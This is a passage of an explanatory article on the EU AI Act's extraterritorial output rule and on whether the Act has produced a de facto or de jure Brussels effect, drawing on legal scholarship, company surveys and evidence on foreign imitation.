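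He draws another argument from Article 2(1)(g), which covers affected persons located in the EU. Parliament's original version applied only where someone had placed the system on the EU market or put it into service there, so a person's location was not enough to bring a foreign company under the Act. An output rule that depended mainly on the affected person's location would undo that choice.

The affected person's location matters only at the third step, which applies to activities that the first two steps don't cover. Bartylla's examples are AI used in arbitration and systems subject to transparency duties, such as chatbots. He accepts that the rule will reach very far in these cases.

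Suppose an American company's headquarters uses AI to screen applicants for a job in Dublin. The AI doesn't control a physical environment, so the second step applies. EU anti-discrimination law regulates employment decisions and would presumably cover this one. The output is therefore used in the EU, and the headquarters is a deployer under the Act. Yusifli reaches a similar conclusion about foreign employers that use AI to monitor and evaluate workers in the EU.

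The result changes if someone in Lyon applies to the same company for a job in New York. A test based on risk to people in the EU would cover the screening, because the applicant is in France. Bartylla's test probably would not, since EU employment law does not normally govern hiring in New York. Bartylla's result seems better, because otherwise a single application from Europe could bring any employer in the world that screens with AI under the Act.

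The second step is less helpful when two EU laws cover the same activity but have different limits. If the American company has no EU office and is hiring someone to work from home in Dublin, anti-discrimination law may apply but the GDPR may not, because a job advert isn't obviously an offer of goods or services. Bartylla's test does not settle which law to use in that case.

Bartylla would also limit the rule for the sake of providers, who bear most of the consequences of what users do. He relies on the principle of proportionality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In his view, the rule should not bind a provider that has done everything reasonable to prevent use of its system's output in the EU, for example by building warnings into the system. The American company that sold software to the Indian contractor could then protect itself, even if the contractor ignored the warnings.

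### Is use in the EU a territorial link?

Scott had examined similar rules a decade before the AI Act. In her second 2014 article, *The new EU "extraterritoriality"*, she observed that EU law, especially financial regulation, was adding novel triggers to the established ones of conduct, nationality and presence. She described the resulting laws as "neither self-evidently territorial nor extraterritorial". Blažo (2025), in *The Mirage of Territoriality*, lists her novel triggers as effects, anti-evasion and a transaction with someone established in the EU. Manfredi (2026), in *Territorial Extension in EU Sanctions Law*, calls the transaction trigger the counterparty principle and adds property as a fourth trigger.

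The output rule requires no evidence of evasion, although Recital 22 makes it sound like an anti-evasion trigger. The EU's 2012 regulation on derivatives has such a trigger, which extends some duties to foreign companies where this is necessary or appropriate to prevent evasion. Manfredi explains that anti-evasion triggers are aimed at artificial arrangements with no economic substance. The output rule would apply even if the Dutch retailer chose the Indian contractor because it was cheap and good.

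The counterparty principle fits the contractor better, because the contractor knowingly deals with a customer in the EU, but it does not fit the American software company, which has no such relationship. An effects trigger could cover both, but the output rule's text has no threshold like the one in *Intel* for how foreseeable or substantial the effects must be.

There is a good argument that use in the EU is itself a territorial link. The Dutch retailer rejects applicants in the Netherlands on the basis of the ranking, and it would be odd if the EU could regulate imports of the software but not of its results. Likewise, in the cosmetics case, animal tests abroad became relevant when a company relied on the data for the EU market. Blažo finds that the EU's Court of Justice tends to answer objections about extraterritoriality by identifying a territorial link, so the Court would probably accept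 this one. The rule would then be territorial extension, because use in the EU triggers it and it takes account of how companies built and ran the system abroad.

However, the cosmetics company itself relied on the data, and the airlines in the aviation case chose to land in the EU. Under the output rule, the person who uses the output in the EU may be a stranger to the provider, and a stranger's decision is a weak basis for what Scott calls a relevant territorial connection. The provider also cannot avoid the law by staying out of the EU.

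This objection is strong for distant providers but not for everyone the rule covers. The Indian contractor and the American headquarters each chose to produce a result for use in the EU, so applying the Act to them is territorial extension or very close to it. The American software company may be connected with the EU only through its customer's choices. The rule's literal wording still covers that company, which comes close to extraterritoriality in Scott's sense. Most of the problem would disappear if the rule applied only when the company could foresee the use, or if it exempted companies that took reasonable precautions.

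Scott thinks that the legality of novel triggers depends partly on safety valves, which limit a law's reach abroad. Under the derivatives regulation, for example, the Commission can declare another country's rules equivalent to the EU's. Article 2 of the AI Act, as it currently appears on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, exempts output used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and foreign public authorities in some kinds of law enforcement cooperation. But it has no equivalence provision for companies under the output rule, so the Indian contractor could not rely on an equally strict Indian law.

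## How does territorial extension relate to the Brussels effect, and has the AI Act produced one?

Territorial extension is a way of writing laws, while the Brussels effect is a possible result of EU laws, in which EU standards spread to places where EU law does not require them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed it in a 2020 book. The effect is de facto when companies choose to follow EU rules in other markets, and de jure when other countries adopt similar laws. By late 2026 a few countries had laws resembling the AI Act and a modest number of foreign companies cited the Act, but there was little evidence that it had led companies to change what they offer people outside the EU.

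Suppose a Canadian company sells CV-screening software to employers in Germany and Brazil. From December 2027, the Act will require it to examine its training data for bias because it sells in Germany. This is territorial extension, since the law applies to the company through its German sales but affects work it does in Toronto. If the company then sells the same version in Brazil, where no law requires the examination, that is a de facto Brussels effect. If Brazil later copies the rule, that is a de jure Brussels effect. A change in the company's work in Toronto is not evidence of either effect, because the Act already requires it.

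Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* uses the term more broadly, distinguishing four Brussels effects: the direct application of EU law to companies abroad, imitation by foreign legislatures, voluntary adoption by companies, and the inclusion of EU standards in international agreements and technical standards. Territorial extension falls under direct application. If that counts as a Brussels effect, the AI Act trivially has one, because its own terms bind foreign sellers. The other three depend on voluntary choices by companies and governments.

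### When would a company apply EU rules everywhere?

Bradford sets five conditions for the de facto effect. The EU market must be large, the EU must have the expertise and powers to regulate well, and its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The targets of regulation must also be inelastic, which means that producers cannot easily divert their business away from the EU, as Crum (2025) explains in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. The last condition is non-divisibility, which means that it is too difficult or expensive to make separate versions for the EU and everyone else.

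In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) apply a revised version of these conditions to the Commission's draft of the AI Act. They treat divisibility as a comparison of profits. Suppose a company would earn €100 million outside the EU from a less restricted product, but only €93 million from the EU-compliant one, after allowing for lost customers and the extra cost of each sale. It will sell the compliant product everywhere only if keeping two versions would cost more than the €7 million difference.

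Territorial extension can increase the cost of keeping separate versions of a product for the EU and elsewhere. If a rule requires a company to tell users they are talking to a machine, the company can easily show that notice only to people in the EU. A rule about how a product is made is harder to confine, because the company may have to make the product twice. Siegmann and Anderljung called this "early forking" and thought it could produce a de facto Brussels effect for large general-purpose models. For example, a provider that leaves out works whose owners have opted out of text and data mining would have to pay for another training run to offer Americans a model trained on those works. But record-keeping rules are easy to confine, because the provider can give its technical documentation to the AI Office without changing anything for customers elsewhere.

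A law that covers more transactions also gives companies more reason to standardise. This follows from Siegmann and Anderljung's argument that companies are more likely to stay in the EU when its market is large, and more likely to sell a single version of their product when the EU makes up more of their sales. The output rule, for instance, could bring some sales to Indian contractors under the Act. A software company that cannot tell which contractors have European clients might find it simplest to make every copy compliant.

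They expected a de facto effect for AI in medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but thought it less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. Most of these systems are high-risk, and the rules for them have been postponed, so the forecasts remain largely untested.

### Does the EU export its norms?

Scott thinks it is inaccurate to say that the EU exports its norms through territorial extension. Bradford, as quoted by Greenleaf, writes of "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets". The two are partly describing different things, since Scott is concerned with how the EU designs its laws and Bradford with how markets and governments respond. A law could defer to other countries as Scott describes and still spread around the world.

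The disagreement is sharper when another country already has its own rules. Under the aviation scheme, the EU could exempt incoming flights from a country that had acted on their emissions. The AI Act has two provisions that look similar. Article 2(4) exempts foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI in law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU, if they offer adequate safeguards for people's rights. Article 39 allows foreign assessment bodies to certify high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the EU's requirements or an equivalent standard.

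Neither provision gives an ordinary company what the aviation directive gave airlines. For example, Article 2(4) doesn't apply to a South Korean company that sells medical AI in France and already complies with South Korea's AI law. If the EU and South Korea had an agreement, a Korean body might be able to assess the company's product under Article 39, but it would still check the product against the EU's rules.

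On this test, the AI Act comes closer to exporting norms than the aviation scheme did. Scott also argues that the EU usually pursues objectives that states have already agreed on internationally, which is partly true of AI. According to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), 193 countries have endorsed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which calls for fairness and transparency. But agreement on fairness doesn't settle how a company should examine its training data, and the EU set its own rules for that in the Act.

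The EU relaxed its demands in 2026 by postponing the high-risk duties, but it did so for everyone and did not ask other countries to act in return. Crum said in 2025 that the Commission was considering a pause because of pressure from the US government and similar signals from European companies and politicians.

The EU also wants an international agreement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a POLITICO report that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had promised to keep seeking one on AI security despite American resistance. The EU has also backed a proposal, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety. But unlike the aviation directive, the AI Act does not require the Commission to consider changing its rules if countries reach an international agreement.

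The lack of an equivalence clause for companies probably also makes a de jure Brussels effect less likely. Under EU data protection law, personal data can flow more freely to countries with adequate protection, which gives their governments a reason to copy the law. Siegmann and Anderljung call this kind of incentive the conditionality channel, and considered it implausible for the AI Act because the law was unlikely to include strong equivalence clauses. An equivalence clause therefore supports both Scott's account and Bradford's, because it lets a foreign law replace the EU's, but usually only if the two are very similar.

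### Do foreign companies follow the Act by choice?

The most cited evidence of a de facto effect is an analysis that the Thomson Reuters Foundation published in July 2026. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 13% of 2,973 companies worldwide had a formal AI governance framework. Of the companies with a framework, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of those citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation describes the Brussels effect as visible but "not yet broad-based".

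Multiplying the percentages gives about 386 companies with a framework, 205 that cite the Act and 96 (about 3% of the sample) that cite it from outside the EU. The foundation's earlier report with UNESCO has almost the same figures, with 2,972 companies and "nearly half" of those citing the Act operating outside the EU. In one place, it also gives the share of companies following a framework as 28.7%, but this must be a mistake, because the same passage says that nearly nine in ten had not publicly committed to one.

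Non-EU companies account for nearly half of the citations largely because they make up more than three quarters of the sample. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO report counts 676 companies in Europe outside the UK. Even if all of them were in the EU, about 16% of EU companies would have cited the Act, compared with about 4% of companies elsewhere.

The foundation collected its data mostly with a language model that read companies' public documents, and analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. The model recorded only explicit statements, so the count could miss companies that follow the Act without mentioning it.

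A bigger problem is that the study cannot distinguish a Brussels effect from ordinary compliance. Hajdari writes that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, apparently because they are based outside the EU. But a company's headquarters does not settle whether the Act applies, as Hajdari also makes clear. American companies account for 35% of the non-EU citations, and many have a significant presence in the EU market, so they are among the most likely to have legal duties there. Hajdari also writes that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's Code of Practice, but providers that offer models in the EU have to meet the duties behind the code anyway.

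To separate the two mechanisms, a researcher would need to know which of the 96 companies the Act covers and whether they apply its standards to products sold only outside the EU. There is better evidence of this kind for the GDPR, because one study measured what people outside the EU received. Siegmann and Anderljung cite this 2019 study, which found that 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another service.

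A company can also cite the Act in its annual report without changing its products to comply with it, and most of the high-risk duties were not yet in force when the foundation did its analysis. Only 12.4% of the companies in the sample reported a policy to ensure human oversight of their AI systems. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times that welcomes the study, accepts that the real test is whether people can challenge harmful outcomes and hold companies to account.

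### Can companies treat the EU separately?

Companies can avoid a single global standard by leaving the EU market or by making a separate version for it. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them.

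That does not fully rule out an effect from the Act, because the dataset ends before the Commission could enforce the rules for models. Still, companies released most models in the EU without delay, and in the first five months of 2026 they did not delay or withhold any publicly released model there. This suggests that the EU market is valuable enough to keep them. But a company that launches in the United States first and in the EU a few months later is already treating the two markets separately, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that EU rules automatically become global rules.

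According to the Brussels Times article, some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services or creating versions just for Europe. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence?* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media.

American critics object to the cost of complying. In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, written for the think tank ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies will bear a disproportionate share because they supply so much of Europe's AI. The Act also allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, which can exceed a company's income from AI. Microsoft's revenue in 2025 was $281.7 billion, 7% of which is about $19.7 billion, while its AI business was on course for about $13 billion a year. Nagrath thinks these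 costs will help Chinese companies, which sell far less in Europe and can spend the money they save on competing elsewhere.

This is mainly an objection to territorial extension. American companies pay more because they sell more in the EU, and a European company with the same sales would have the same duties. The point about fines is stronger, because worldwide turnover includes business unrelated to AI or Europe. But the percentages are upper limits, and regulators can impose much smaller fines. An American company competing with Chinese companies in Africa or Latin America can sell a less restricted product there whenever that is more profitable. If the Act's costs are as high as Nagrath suggests, more companies should want to do this, and the Brussels effect would be weaker.

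### Have other countries copied the Act?

Other countries have imitated the Act less than its supporters hoped, and CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds few imitators. Peru has two AI laws that echo the Act, though analysts doubt it has the oversight to enforce them. CEPA found similar frameworks in preparation only in Canada and Brazil. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when its parliament was prorogued. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk, much as the Act does, and sent it to the lower house.

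South Korea is a better example because its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it has stricter duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, which resembles the EU's high-risk category. It also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users there, and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. South Korea seems to have borrowed some of the EU's structure, but its law is less severe. It bans no uses outright, and its maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, is tiny by EU standards. Because the EU delayed its high-risk duties, South Korea's high-impact duties took effect first.

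Even a close resemblance wouldn't prove that a country copied the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that copying is difficult to distinguish from an independent response to the same problem. China, for example, regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, before the EU had adopted its Act.

Crum offers a different explanation, based on what Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call experimentalist governance. On this view, governments facing an uncertain problem try different rules, watch each other's results and copy what seems to work, rather than all following one regulator's standard. Crum thinks this suits AI because its risks are less well understood than those of earlier digital technologies and the Act mostly prescribes procedures, leaving a lot open. South Korea's selective borrowing fits this account quite well. But the theory allows for both convergence and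 lasting differences, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against it. Governments also have few results to learn from until the EU applies its high-risk rules.

Marco Almada and Anca Radu worry about the Act becoming a global model. As Crum summarises their argument, the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with product-safety methods, which are too limited for the purpose. Countries that copied the Act would copy this weakness and might end up protecting rights less well. A country that added the Act's rules to its own strong rights laws might avoid this. The risk is greater where a government replaces stronger protections with the Act's rules, or treats compliance with them as enough.
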